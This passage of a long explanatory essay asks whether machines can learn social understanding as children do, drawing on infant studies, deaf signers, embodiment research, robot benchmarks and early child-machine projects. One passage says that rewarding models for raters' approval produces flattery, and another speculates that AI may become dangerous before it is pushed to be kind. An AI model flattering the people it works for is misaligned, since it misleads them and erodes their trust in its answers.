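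A partner gives a learner a reason to listen and replies that fit what the learner does, but only the replies clearly carry over to machines. Recordings may include a parent correcting another child's mistake, but they can't include corrections of mistakes that only this learner makes. The student models that Cook and colleagues trained benefited from comments on their own failed attempts. None of the experiments with children shows how much of a partner's value comes from such corrections, because the toddlers on video calls got both fitting replies and a reason to listen.

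Kuhl and colleagues report that young zebra finches, a type of songbird, usually need contact with an adult tutor to learn its song, but can also learn from a recording if they play it themselves by pressing a key. The recording can't correct the bird, so control over when to listen seems to provide some of the benefit of a tutor. A boxed system could have the same kind of control if its developers let it choose which recordings to study next.

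## How much of human social ability is innate?

Children learn about people from far less language than machines do. Most children pass the standard false-belief test at four or five, after hearing perhaps 10 to 35 million words. OLMo 2 needed at least ten thousand times as much text just to do better than chance.

One explanation is that evolution prepared children for social life. If so, a machine without that preparation may fail to learn social skills from the same data. Comparing children with OLMo 2 can't prove this, because children also see and touch things and get answers from other people. OLMo 2 also eventually succeeded, which suggests that preparation makes learning faster but not that it is necessary.

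Babies could be born prepared to learn social skills in several ways. Innate knowledge would be something like expecting, before any experience, that people act on their beliefs. Innate attention would be a tendency to look at faces or listen to voices, which would help a baby learn about people without giving it any of that knowledge in advance. Innate drives would make some outcomes feel good or bad, so that a child enjoys company and hates being laughed at.

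A machine might get by without innate social knowledge, because it can learn from data what a baby knows at birth. Developers can also direct its attention by choosing the data. Innate drives are harder to replace, because recordings show what people do when they feel proud or lonely but don't make the learner feel anything.

### Faces

The best evidence for innate attention to faces comes from newborns. In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved drawings in front of 40 babies who were nine minutes old on average. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face than to follow the same features in a jumbled order. Other researchers later replicated the result, but some also found that newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half, even if it looks nothing like a face.

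In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces social behaviour, describes a very simple mechanism for detecting faces. There is some evidence that a small region of the human brainstem responds from birth to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, which would let it detect faces while containing almost no knowledge of them.

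Researchers can't keep a human baby from seeing faces, but they have done this with monkeys. Yoichi Sugita (2008) had masked carers raise infant monkeys so that they saw no faces for 6 to 24 months. The monkeys still looked longer at photographs of faces than at photographs of objects, and they could tell individual human and monkey faces apart. Sugita then let each monkey see only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. Afterwards they were good at telling apart faces of the kind they had seen but poor at it with the other kind, much as American babies lose the ability to tell Mandarin sounds apart.

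Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2017) got a different result. Normally raised monkeys develop patches of brain that respond mainly to faces. Three monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop these patches, although they did develop ones that respond to hands. When shown pictures, normally raised monkeys looked mostly at faces, while the deprived monkeys looked at hands, which they had seen their carers use to bring food.

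The two studies may be compatible. Sugita gave the monkeys a choice between a face and an object, and a weak innate preference for faces could decide that choice but still be outweighed by a learned interest in hands. What monkeys look at would then depend slightly on innate preference and mostly on experience. Both studies used few animals, so this is only a guess.

A language model has little need for an innate push to attend to people, but a machine that explored for itself might need one. Byrnes has argued that a learner driven only by curiosity might study the colours of pebbles for ever unless something directed its attention to people.

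### Do newborns copy what they see?

In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. They later reported the same for newborns. This would be striking evidence of innate knowledge, because a baby that has never seen its own face would have to know which part of it corresponds to the adult's tongue.

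Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) showed 106 babies eleven different actions, testing each baby four times between one and nine weeks of age. The babies stuck out their tongues about as often after seeing other actions as after seeing someone stick out a tongue. Babies also do this when something interests them, such as music, so earlier studies may have mistaken excitement for copying. Meltzoff and others replied that the study was poorly designed and that its data did show some copying of tongue movements.

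A 2021 analysis of 336 measured effects found a sizeable average effect in favour of newborn imitation, but the size depended on which research group had done the work. Newborn imitation is therefore an uncertain basis for arguing that social ability is or isn't innate.

### Do babies prefer those who help?

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a puppet struggling up a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either character, 88% of the ten-month-olds and all of the six-month-olds chose the helper, according to PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* The study included only a few dozen babies.

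Critics suggested that the babies simply liked the character they associated with bouncing, since the climber bounced after being helped. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) compared this explanation with a social one and reported that the babies' preference for the helper depended on whether the climber had looked towards its goal. A climber that looks uphill seems to want to reach the top, so pushing it up counts as help.

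Other laboratories then had trouble reproducing the original result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), only 16 of 32 babies reached for the helper, even though Hamlin had given the team detailed advice. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to repeat a related experiment, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped to open a box.

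The largest test of whether babies prefer helpers came from ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same experiment in many laboratories. Lucca and colleagues (2024) report that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies and could use results from 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34% preferred the helper. Of those who saw characters push a lifeless object instead, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%.

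This is strong evidence against a large, easily observed preference for helpers in the hill experiment, but weaker evidence that babies have no such preference at all. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, point out that the preference may not be real, the method may fail to detect it, or the COVID-19 pandemic may even have affected the results.

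*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) found the preference again by a newer, different method. Babies watched a puppet show over a video call, in which one rabbit returned a bear's ball and another ran off with it. Of the 24 babies, 22 looked longer at the helpful rabbit, with average looking times of 10.1 seconds for the helpful rabbit and 6.6 for the other. Woo and colleagues add that pooled analyses of the published studies find a preference even when failed replications are included.

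The babies' preference was less reliable when the rabbits behaved inconsistently. When a rabbit behaved one way four times and then the opposite way once, one planned analysis found a preference for the more helpful rabbit and others didn't. When the inconsistent act came first, the preference disappeared. Real people are often inconsistent, so even a real preference would help a child only a little in judging them. By eleven months, babies have also spent thousands of waking hours with people who help them, so they could have learned to like helpers.

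ManyBabies did confirm one social preference. Across 67 laboratories, babies paid more attention to the high, singsong speech that many adults use with them than to ordinary adult speech. But the preference was stronger in babies growing up with North American English, the language of the recordings, so experience shapes it too.

### Beliefs before language

Children usually pass spoken false-belief tests from about age four, but in 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds seemed surprised when someone with a false belief about an object's location reached for the right place. If babies understand beliefs so early, some of that understanding may be innate.

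*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes the disagreement over such results. Some researchers think that babies understand beliefs as well as older children do but find tests that require an answer too demanding. Others think babies follow a rule such as "people go to where they last saw something", or keep track of what another person has registered without understanding that the person could be mistaken about it. The same doubt applies to language models.

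Recent results give reason for caution. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months* used the widening of babies' pupils as a sign of surprise. At 18 months, about 50 babies in each condition showed no sign of predicting a person's actions from that person's belief. The results for false beliefs were nearly seven times as likely if pupil widening did not differ between the outcomes as if it did. But the babies didn't predict correctly when the belief was true either, so the test may have been too hard for them for reasons unrelated to false beliefs.

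The same study suggests that younger babies are sensitive to other people's views in a cruder way. At nine months, they appeared to misremember where an object was, in line with what another person had seen. By 18 months, they remembered its location correctly. Being swayed by someone else's view might be a step towards understanding it, but it doesn't amount to understanding.

ManyBabies has also tested whether toddlers use what a person knows to predict where that person will go, as shown by where the toddlers look. McMillan and colleagues list this project among three whose results were null or the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. No one has yet reliably shown that babies understand false beliefs. This is mildly encouraging for the idea that machines can learn social skills, because it means children may learn more of theirs.

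### Children without a family

Babies' innate social abilities are not enough on their own. The strongest evidence comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began around 2000. Romanian institutions at the time housed many abandoned children, cared for by a few staff working in shifts. The researchers chose 136 children aged between 6 and 31 months and randomly assigned half to move to foster families. Romania had hardly any foster care, so the project recruited and paid the families. It did not stop children in the other group from leaving the institutions if a place became available elsewhere.

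The random draw matters because healthier or more charming children usually find homes first. Here, children were chosen at random, so later differences between the groups must come from the offer of a family or from chance.

At three and a half, about 49% of the foster group had a secure attachment to a carer, meaning that they went to that person for comfort and could then return to playing. The figure was about 18% in the group that had stayed in institutional care and about 65% among local children who had never lived in an institution. Children who moved to foster care before the age of two did better than those who moved later, although the age at which a child moved was not randomly assigned.

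The children in the institutions had human brains and bodies and saw other people every day, but they mostly lacked an adult who knew and responded to them. This fits the claim that social development needs feedback. However, the children also had fewer toys, less conversation and less to do, and moving to a foster family changed all of these at once. The study therefore shows that innate preparation needs the right surroundings, but it doesn't show which part of those surroundings matters.

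### Deaf children in hearing families

Deaf children provide a more specific test, because many grow up in loving families but can't easily talk with them. More than nine in ten have hearing parents, many of whom sign little or not at all.

In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave a false-belief test to 26 deaf Australian children aged 8 to 13. Only 35% passed, although most hearing children pass by age five. Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007) then compared 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Those with deaf parents, who had signed with them from birth, did as well as hearing children of the same age, while those with hearing parents were well behind. Deafness itself therefore can't be the cause of the delay.

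The delay could matter in everyday life. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a harder test in which a child criticises a toy aeroplane without realising that the listener gave it as a present. Anyone who doesn't keep track of what each person in the story knows will miss the insult.

The deaf children with hearing parents had affection, playmates and plenty of reactions to what they did, but they lacked talk, especially about what people think and want. In Schick and colleagues' study, vocabulary and the grasp of sentences such as "she thinks the toy is in the box" predicted how well a child did. This supports the view that social knowledge can come from language, which a text-trained model has in abundance. However, the children who did well had acquired their language in conversation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the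 words from the effect of the exchange.

### A new language in Managua

Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another and used a few home-made gestures with their families. Then new schools in Managua brought hundreds of deaf children together. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, with little success, but the children began to sign to one another in the playground and on the bus.

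The first pupils pooled their gestures into a shared but fairly simple system. Younger children who joined in the 1980s made it more regular. Ann Senghas and colleagues (2004) asked people to describe a cat rolling down a hill. Nicaraguans who could hear gestured the rolling and the downward movement together, and the first signers mostly did the same. Later signers tended to make one sign for rolling and another for down, much as spoken languages use separate words.

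No adult had taught the children this grammar, and they had no recordings to learn it from. They must have relied on something innate, either an ability specific to language or a more general ability to find patterns, together with a wish to communicate. But isolated deaf children hadn't produced a full language at home, so the children in the group also needed each other.

The same community provides evidence against relying on preparation. Jennie Pyers and Senghas (2009) gave false-belief tests to fewer than twenty signers, using picture stories so that a limited vocabulary wouldn't lower anyone's score. The first signers, by then in their twenties, did worse than teenagers who had learned the richer language as small children. The older group also used fewer signs for thinking and knowing. Two years later, they had learned more of these signs and did much better on the test.

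These adults had lived among people for over twenty years, with working bodies, normal human drives and daily feedback, and they still failed a test that most five-year-olds pass. The sample is tiny, and people who fail a picture test may still manage well enough with friends. But their improvement within two years is hard to explain by innate ability. It suggests that people learn some of what they know about minds through words that earlier speakers developed, and the text that models learn from contains those words.

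### Many built-in reactions or a few?

These studies don't settle how many drives humans have from birth, because they mostly test what children notice and understand. Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who both write about AI and the brain, have argued at length about how many there are.

In one exchange, Byrnes traced pride, fairness, guilt, affection and revenge to reactions that genes build into the brain. Cannell agreed that anger and empathy have an innate basis but thought most of the list follows from these two and learning. On Cannell's view, guilt is regret combined with empathy, a sense of injustice is anger combined with an understanding of what someone else intended, and revenge is what a person plans while angry.

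The sharpest disagreement is about social status. Cannell thinks the brain has a general drive for empowerment, which means having many options for the future. A baby learns to control its limbs because that gives it more options. It then learns that its parents' beliefs and moods also affect what it can do, so the same drive leads it to try to influence them. The desire for high status would grow out of this drive without any gene for it.

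Byrnes replies that babies can't work out what will empower them years later. People who are quick to take revenge may gain from it, since others learn not to provoke them, but most have never thought of that advantage and just have that temperament. Byrnes also argues that if people wanted status only because it is useful, it would be odd for some to care about it much more than others for partly genetic reasons. Cannell answers that genes could produce such differences by adjusting general settings, such as how strongly a child prefers exploring to gaining control.

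*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* puts the wish to be liked and admired at the centre of Byrnes's account. But genes can't refer directly to something like an insult, because a brain has to learn what insults are. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) proposes that older parts of the brain use crude innate signals, such as the blob detector for faces, to detect when another person is present, and can then attach feelings to whatever the learning parts have worked out about that person.

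*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two of the resulting rewards. Sympathy makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. When the friend's feelings are about oneself, the same mechanism makes it pleasant to be liked, and Byrnes derives pride and much of people's respect for norms from this. The effects reverse for enemies, which produces spite.

This simple mechanism would explain a lot, but it is a hypothesis about brain circuits that nobody has directly observed. It is also too easy to explain behavior by status. One commenter on *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* noted that if a man sees his friends, we can say he gains status with them, and if he works late, we can say he gains it at the office.

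Byrnes and Cannell agree more than their examples suggest. Byrnes estimated that fully describing what humans find rewarding would take thousands of lines of code, and Cannell found that reasonable. Cannell has also proposed a way for crude innate detectors to connect with learned concepts that is similar to Byrnes's. Both expect a machine to lack human empathy unless its designers find a way to build it in.

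### Could a good upbringing be enough?

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, the AI alignment researcher Scott Viteri is more optimistic. He argues that for a capable enough AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the hardware and the learning algorithm, and concludes that developers should try to be good parents.

The main argument is that minds that work well resemble each other. Different image-recognition networks end up with similar parts, such as curve detectors, because these are useful. Viteri thinks values are built from concepts and come under the same pressure to be useful. If octopuses ever invented modern AI, they would first have had to build computers and global supply chains, which requires cooperation on a huge scale. Viteri expects such octopuses to have fairly human values.

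Viteri acknowledges a gap in this argument. Successful cooperation doesn't guarantee kindness, because a civilisation could cooperate superbly to make paperclips. Viteri also expects AI to become dangerous before there has been much pressure on it to be nice, and thinks it may one day regret how it behaved in that early period.

Byrnes argued that a loving upbringing would not affect every machine as it affects a child. His first example was a rock raised in a loving family. When Viteri objected that a rock is not an AI, Byrnes instead described a robot that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. This robot is an AI, but it will learn only chess, however loving its family. Children play with each other because they want to. A machine needs some equivalent of that desire before an upbringing can affect it in the same way, and programmers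 have to provide it.

Viteri accepted that programmers must build something in, but argued that it can be quite little. They could design the loop through which a model observes, acts and updates itself, without writing down what is right and wrong. The remaining dispute is over how much a designer has to specify. The Bucharest and Managua studies can't settle this, because every child in them already had human drives.

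### Learning from other people's drives

A supporter of passive data can reply that a predictor doesn't need drives of its own, because it can learn how proud, lonely or furious people behaved from the text they wrote. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls AI a cultural technology, and Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* raises the possibility that it is a very sophisticated library. If so, it could contain everything people have written about jealousy without having that emotion itself.

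This is a good reply about knowledge of people. Many humans understand feelings they don't share, and Byrnes himself points out that some psychopaths know exactly what honour requires but don't care about it. But as the same example shows, the reply leaves out motivation. Understanding what would comfort the host who lost a job doesn't make anyone want to comfort them, and a psychopath could use the same understanding to hurt them.

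Post-training can give a model something a little like the human wish to be liked, by rewarding it for raters' approval. This is a crude substitute, as the resulting flattery suggests. Byrnes notes that people can take pride in being honest even when nobody will find out, for example by imagining how someone they admire, real or fictional, would see them. Rewarding a model only for pleasing its raters gives it no reason to develop anything similar, though it may imitate such people because of its pretraining.

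Drives also make people react to situations that nobody has recorded, and so learn from them. A newcomer who feels uneasy when everyone at the table goes quiet has a reason to find out what went wrong, even if no book describes that household. The children in Managua had no grammatical language to copy and made one because they wanted to be understood. Machines can also invent simple codes, as in the signalling games, but they do so because a developer chose to reward them for it.

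## Does understanding people require a body?

The deaf children in Managua built a language with their hands. Most hearing babies also use their hands to communicate, and begin to point at around their first birthday, when they can say only a few words. Adults look where they point and name what is there. People who think that understanding others requires a body often start from this exchange. They argue that it gives words their meaning, and that a machine without a body would lack the foundation for everything it learned later.

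A body might be necessary for learning about people, or only for dealing with them in person. The dispute is about whether a machine that has never had a body can understand why someone might want a hug, not whether it needs arms to give one.

### Words that depend on pointing

In a 2013 forum debate, one commenter based the argument on words such as "this", "there", "soon" and "you", which refer to different things in different situations. To follow the request "put it over there", a listener has to know where the speaker is standing, looking or pointing. The rules for these words also vary between cultures. Speakers of some languages give compass directions instead of using left and right, and in a steep river valley "up" can mean "away from the river". The commenter predicted that a robot unable to point or notice pointing would misunderstand a great deal, perhaps without anyone realising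 it.

The commenter added that people place even abstract things in the space around them. Films of conversations show speakers treating the space behind them as yesterday, or pointing left whenever they mention a particular person. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson have argued since 1980 that much abstract language draws on bodily experience, as in "a warm welcome", "a close friend" or "grasping an idea". If they are right, a system that has never felt warmth or been near anyone may know how people use these words but miss part of what they mean.

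Some of the evidence for this view has held up better than the rest. Jana Iverson and Susan Goldin-Meadow reported in 1998 that people blind from birth gesture while they talk, even to a blind listener, which suggests that gestures help speakers as well as listeners. The commenter also cited experiments in which people moved a hand faster when the movement matched the direction implied by a sentence, such as away from the body for a sentence about giving. But when 18 laboratories repeated a version of this experiment for a study published in 2022, none found a reliable effect. Later, larger studies also failed to replicate a well-known finding that people judge a stranger's personality to be warmer after holding hot coffee.

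Other participants in the debate replied that people understand each other well by telephone, where they cannot see each other point. The commenter answered that callers draw on memories of earlier gestures. That is a fair answer, since telephone calls show only that people can do without gestures once they know a language. But it is about how humans learn, and other minds might learn differently. One participant compared the argument to concluding from birds that a flying machine must flap its wings. The commenter eventually admitted to having no idea whether all possible minds must rely on pointing.

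A machine without fingers can also understand pointing if it can see the scene and work out which object the person is pointing at. Video shows such scenes, so the argument from pointing is mainly an argument against learning from text alone.

### Does a mind have to be somewhere?

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao argues more broadly that AI systems lack two properties they need. One is being situated, which means having a position in the world and a boundary between oneself and everything else. The other is being embodied, which means being made of matter that one tries to protect. A baby has both. It can touch nearby things, while distant ones only shift as it moves its head, and this regularity helps it distinguish itself from everything else. Internet data, Rao writes, isn't "about anything, the way an infant's visual field is about the world". He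 thinks a system trained on it could have at best a dreamlike experience, without space or distance.

Text does carry some information about space, because its writers live in the same world. People who have never met all describe Versailles as close to Paris. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed in 2023 that they could read the approximate positions of cities and landmarks from the numbers inside Llama 2, a model trained on text. One reader of Rao's essay pointed out that the internet is full of webcams and other sensors.

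Another reader replied that if machines need a robot body, engineers can build one. Rao largely accepts this, and allows that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, may have had a very limited experience of a world. A physical body would then be just one way to meet Rao's conditions.

Rao mainly asks whether an AI has subjective experience, which is separate from whether it has social skill. A system without such experience might still work out that a host is upset despite saying everything is fine.

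### Two kittens with the same view

In a famous 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether perception needs a moving body. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, then put each pair in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked while the other rode in a carriage that copied the walker's movements, so both saw much the same things. *Rediscovering Richard Held* describes how the researchers then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass surface with a shallow drop visible under one side and a deep one under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two apart. The riders also didn't blink at approaching objects or reach out their paws when lowered towards a surface.

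The two kittens saw the same sights and learned different things, which seems to show that watching isn't enough. But every test required the kittens to move. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* discusses the objection that the riders may have seen exactly what the walkers saw but not learned which movements go with which sights. The riders also caught up after about two days of moving freely in the light. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens could learn to avoid the deep side without walking if something held their attention, such as toy cars racing past.

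The kittens are therefore better evidence about guiding one's own movements than about understanding what others do. Someone who had only watched dinner parties might know which jokes the guests would like but still tell them half a second too late.

### People with unusual bodies

Some psychologists think that people understand actions by silently rehearsing them, so that seeing someone reach for a cup activates the viewer's own plans for reaching. People born without hands have no such plans. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) tested five people born with missing or severely shortened arms in eight experiments on recognising, predicting and remembering arm movements. Despite some variation between individuals, they did as well as people with typical arms. They even made the same mistake that researchers had previously taken as a sign of silent rehearsal, which is to see a moving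 arm slightly ahead of its real position unless the position ahead would be awkward for a human arm.

The same researchers found a limit in 2023. People born without arms were worse at recognising arm actions than leg actions when they saw only points of light attached to a moving body. Having the relevant limb seems to help when the view is poor.

Studies of facial expressions have had similar results. Moebius syndrome paralyses the face from birth, so people who have it can't copy the expressions they see. Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto (2010) found that 37 adults with the condition recognised emotions in photographs as accurately as 37 adults without it. In a 2020 study, eleven people with the syndrome took harder tests. Some did worse than normal, but others didn't, so people don't need to copy an expression to recognise it.

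People with facial paralysis have more trouble being understood, and strangers tend to judge them less happy than they are. Those who have had the condition since birth often compensate with their voices and gestures. The body therefore affects social learning indirectly, because other people respond to the feelings they think it shows. A robot with a stiff face could get misleading feedback for the same reason.

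Studies of blind people show how much language can replace a missing sense. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that adults blind from birth understand colour much as sighted people do. They expect two lemons to be the same colour but not two cars, and they can explain why. They agree less with sighted people about the colours of particular animals. Blind people apparently learn how colour works from language better than they learn the colours of particular things, even though sighted people could easily put those colours into words.

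Blind people can also understand what it means for others to see. In 2009 Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe found that adults blind from birth used the same brain regions as sighted adults to think about other people's beliefs, including beliefs that came from seeing something. But blind children often pass false-belief tests later than sighted children, in some studies by several years. Sight may make it easier to learn what others know without being necessary.

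Learning to talk doesn't require walking either. Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll studied toddlers with a form of spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle disease that can prevent children from ever walking, and reported that their language was, if anything, advanced for their age. However, Eric Walle and Joseph Campos (2014) found that babies' vocabularies grew faster once they could walk, perhaps because walkers carry things to their parents and get a reply. A child who can't walk may get those replies by calling out instead.

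These studies are mostly small, but together they make it unlikely that understanding people requires a typical body. They don't show that a mind could do without any body. Someone who can't see the host's face can hear the host's voice, and someone without hands can still feel hungry, tired or embarrassed. The people studied also grew up among others who responded to them. A system with no body has none of these substitutes unless its data or designers supply them.

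### Learning to move an arm from video

Developers decide when to give a machine a body, so they can test what it learns without one, which they can't do with humans. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system that learned about the physical world almost entirely from internet video. The training program hid parts of each video, and the system learned to predict a compressed description of what was missing. It didn't have to predict every pixel, so it could ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves.

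The system was trained on over a million hours of video, according to *World Models* (2026). It scored 77.3% on a test of recognising movements. On another test, which used video from people's kitchens, its top five guesses included the person's next action about 40% of the time. Predicting what a cook will do next is a small part of understanding people, but someone helping in the kitchen needs to do it.

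The researchers then trained the system on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, so that it could predict the result of each movement. This was one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of video. To act, the system predicts the results of many possible movements and chooses those that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. It could pick up and move objects with real robot arms in new places, without rewards or training for those tasks, but people had to supply intermediate goals for longer tasks.

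The 62 hours of data were also passive, because people had operated the robots, so V-JEPA 2 learned to control an arm before it had ever moved one. Unlike the kittens that rode in the carriage, it had a record of which movement went with which change in the view. A learner may need that record rather than the experience of moving. But the robot moved objects such as cups, which don't react to how someone hands them over.

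### Language models that control robots

General-purpose language models have recently become good at controlling robots. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could specify the exact positions a robot's gripper should move to, whereas earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions to another system. Astra used a cheap robot arm and some brushes to make a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge on its fifth attempt.

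Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with a head camera and two three-fingered hands in ten household and industrial tasks. It had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

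GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes playing a melody on a toy piano or adding on an abacus. Every model could walk the robot to its goal when the robot had nothing to carry. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine.

Real robots are harder to control, but progress there is just as fast. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model in that test to unfold a T-shirt, after others had failed in 143 attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) now ranks language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

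These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a mind must grow up in a body to understand space and movement. They don't prove that text and pictures are enough, because the models' training may have included recordings of robots, and the practice runs gave them some experience of acting. Part of the skill can also come from the robot's controller. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained in advance. Such controllers typically learn to balance and walk by trial and error in simulation.

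### Seeing what people are doing

Models that can steer a robot still misread some simple pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Another AI model sorted the errors, and a second model's sorting gave nearly the same share for perception.

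The 73% doesn't mean that leading models see poorly, because about 58% of the questions came with an image and weaker models made most of the mistakes. People answering one version of each question were right 90.8% of the time, while GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of the full set. But extra reasoning hardly helped with images, so it may not make up for poor vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its reliability fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical tasks but only 3 on visual ones.

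Models do much worse when they have to infer something about people from what they see. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions about images and silent videos, such as why a person stops running after a bus. People answered 89.1% of the social questions correctly. The best of the 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 46.1% correctly, and the models averaged 24.4%. Social questions were the hardest kind for 21 of the models. The test didn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap may already be smaller.

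*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), an article by Elorian, a company that helped to create the test, describes a photograph of several people near a small aircraft in a hangar. Three leading models identified the people as visitors on every attempt, but the aircraft's open access panels show that they are crew preparing it. The models surely learned from text that crews open panels, so they probably failed to notice the panels or to recognise that they mattered. This resembles the models' trouble with the mouldy Pringles, where they had the information about what Mary couldn't see but didn't use it.

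A body might help correct these errors by letting a model look again. Guo and colleagues tested something close to this by giving models tools to crop, enlarge and re-examine the pictures. Accuracy on social questions rose by between 7 and 22 percentage points, and the models overlooked fewer cues and misidentified fewer people and objects. But errors about depth, in which a model took things that overlapped in the picture to be lined up in space, fell only from 102 to 101. A robot could correct many of these by stepping to one side to get a different view, which enlarging a picture can't provide.

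More or better video might also correct them, because footage from a moving camera reveals depth to anyone who watches it. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher on the videos when it received up to 500 frames of each instead of 10. Much of its trouble with people may therefore come from how little of a scene it receives, since a glance lasting a fifth of a second easily falls between two widely spaced frames.

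### Timing, gaze and touch

None of the robot tests above required dealing with a person, so they leave most face-to-face skills untested. A robot may be able to carry a box to a shelf without knowing how close to stand to the person waiting for it.

Conversation requires much faster timing than housework. Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009) compared ten languages and found that people typically answer a question after about a fifth of a second. Preparing even a short reply takes longer than that, so listeners must start preparing before the speaker has finished. GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds between movements in the demonstrations that Williams describes. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes such delays to slow reasoning and limited internet speeds, and predicts that engineers will overcome them. Learning from recordings what a pause means and how long it usually lasts can't make a system fast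 enough to avoid awkward pauses of its own.

People use their eyes to influence others as well as to see. Bilge Mutlu and colleagues (2009) programmed a robot to look at people in ways based on observations of human conversation. Its gaze signalled whether it was addressing people, including them as listeners or leaving them out, and they behaved accordingly 97% of the time. The robot had no experience of being looked at, and even this face-to-face skill came partly from passive data. But the robot followed a fixed plan, whereas a guest has to notice when someone wants to join the conversation and make room for them.

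Recordings represent touch poorly. Ordinary video, for example, shows where a hand rests but not how hard it presses. Matthew Hertenstein and colleagues (2006) asked people to convey emotions by touching a stranger's forearm. The strangers, who couldn't see the person touching them, recognised anger, fear, disgust, love, gratitude and sympathy between 48% and 83% of the time.

A sense of force may matter less than it seems, at least for handling objects. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require one. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, after training on more demonstrations.

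Physical contact with people is less predictable than handling objects, because people react to it. Alexis Block and Katherine Kuchenbecker (2019) had a robot hug 30 people, who preferred it to be soft and warm and to let go as soon as they were ready. A robot could learn how firmly people usually squeeze from thousands of human hugs recorded by clothing with pressure sensors. But to know when a particular person wants it to let go, the robot would still have to feel them begin to pull away.

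## What have machines built to learn like toddlers achieved?

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed building a machine with a child's mind and educating it, instead of trying to imitate an adult mind. He had already tried this on a small scale, in an experiment that Proudfoot describes in *Child machines*. The machine started with an incomplete program and filled the gaps with tentative instructions, which the teacher could cancel with a "pain" signal or make permanent with a "pleasure" signal. Turing had no suitable computer, so someone had to work through the steps with pencil and paper. The machine learned so slowly that he called the result disappointing.

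Turing saw that rewards and punishments were not enough to teach a machine, and that the teacher also needed some way to tell it things. He joked that a child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. He thought a machine could manage without most of a body, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education works if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But he expected such a machine to struggle with languages, because he thought they depended too much on senses and movement. Language models have since shown that he was wrong about languages, though they learned from text rather than from a teacher.

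Engineers returned to his idea in the 1990s. People spoke in baby talk to Kismet, a robot head with a childlike face, and even apologised for disturbing it. The makers of Diego-san, a robot toddler, found that babies time their smiles to make their mothers smile as much as possible while smiling as little as possible themselves. When they programmed this timing into the robot, people responded to the robot as they would to a baby. The timing is a real face-to-face skill, but the engineers learned it by studying babies, and the robot only followed their program.

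### DeeChee learns to say "red"

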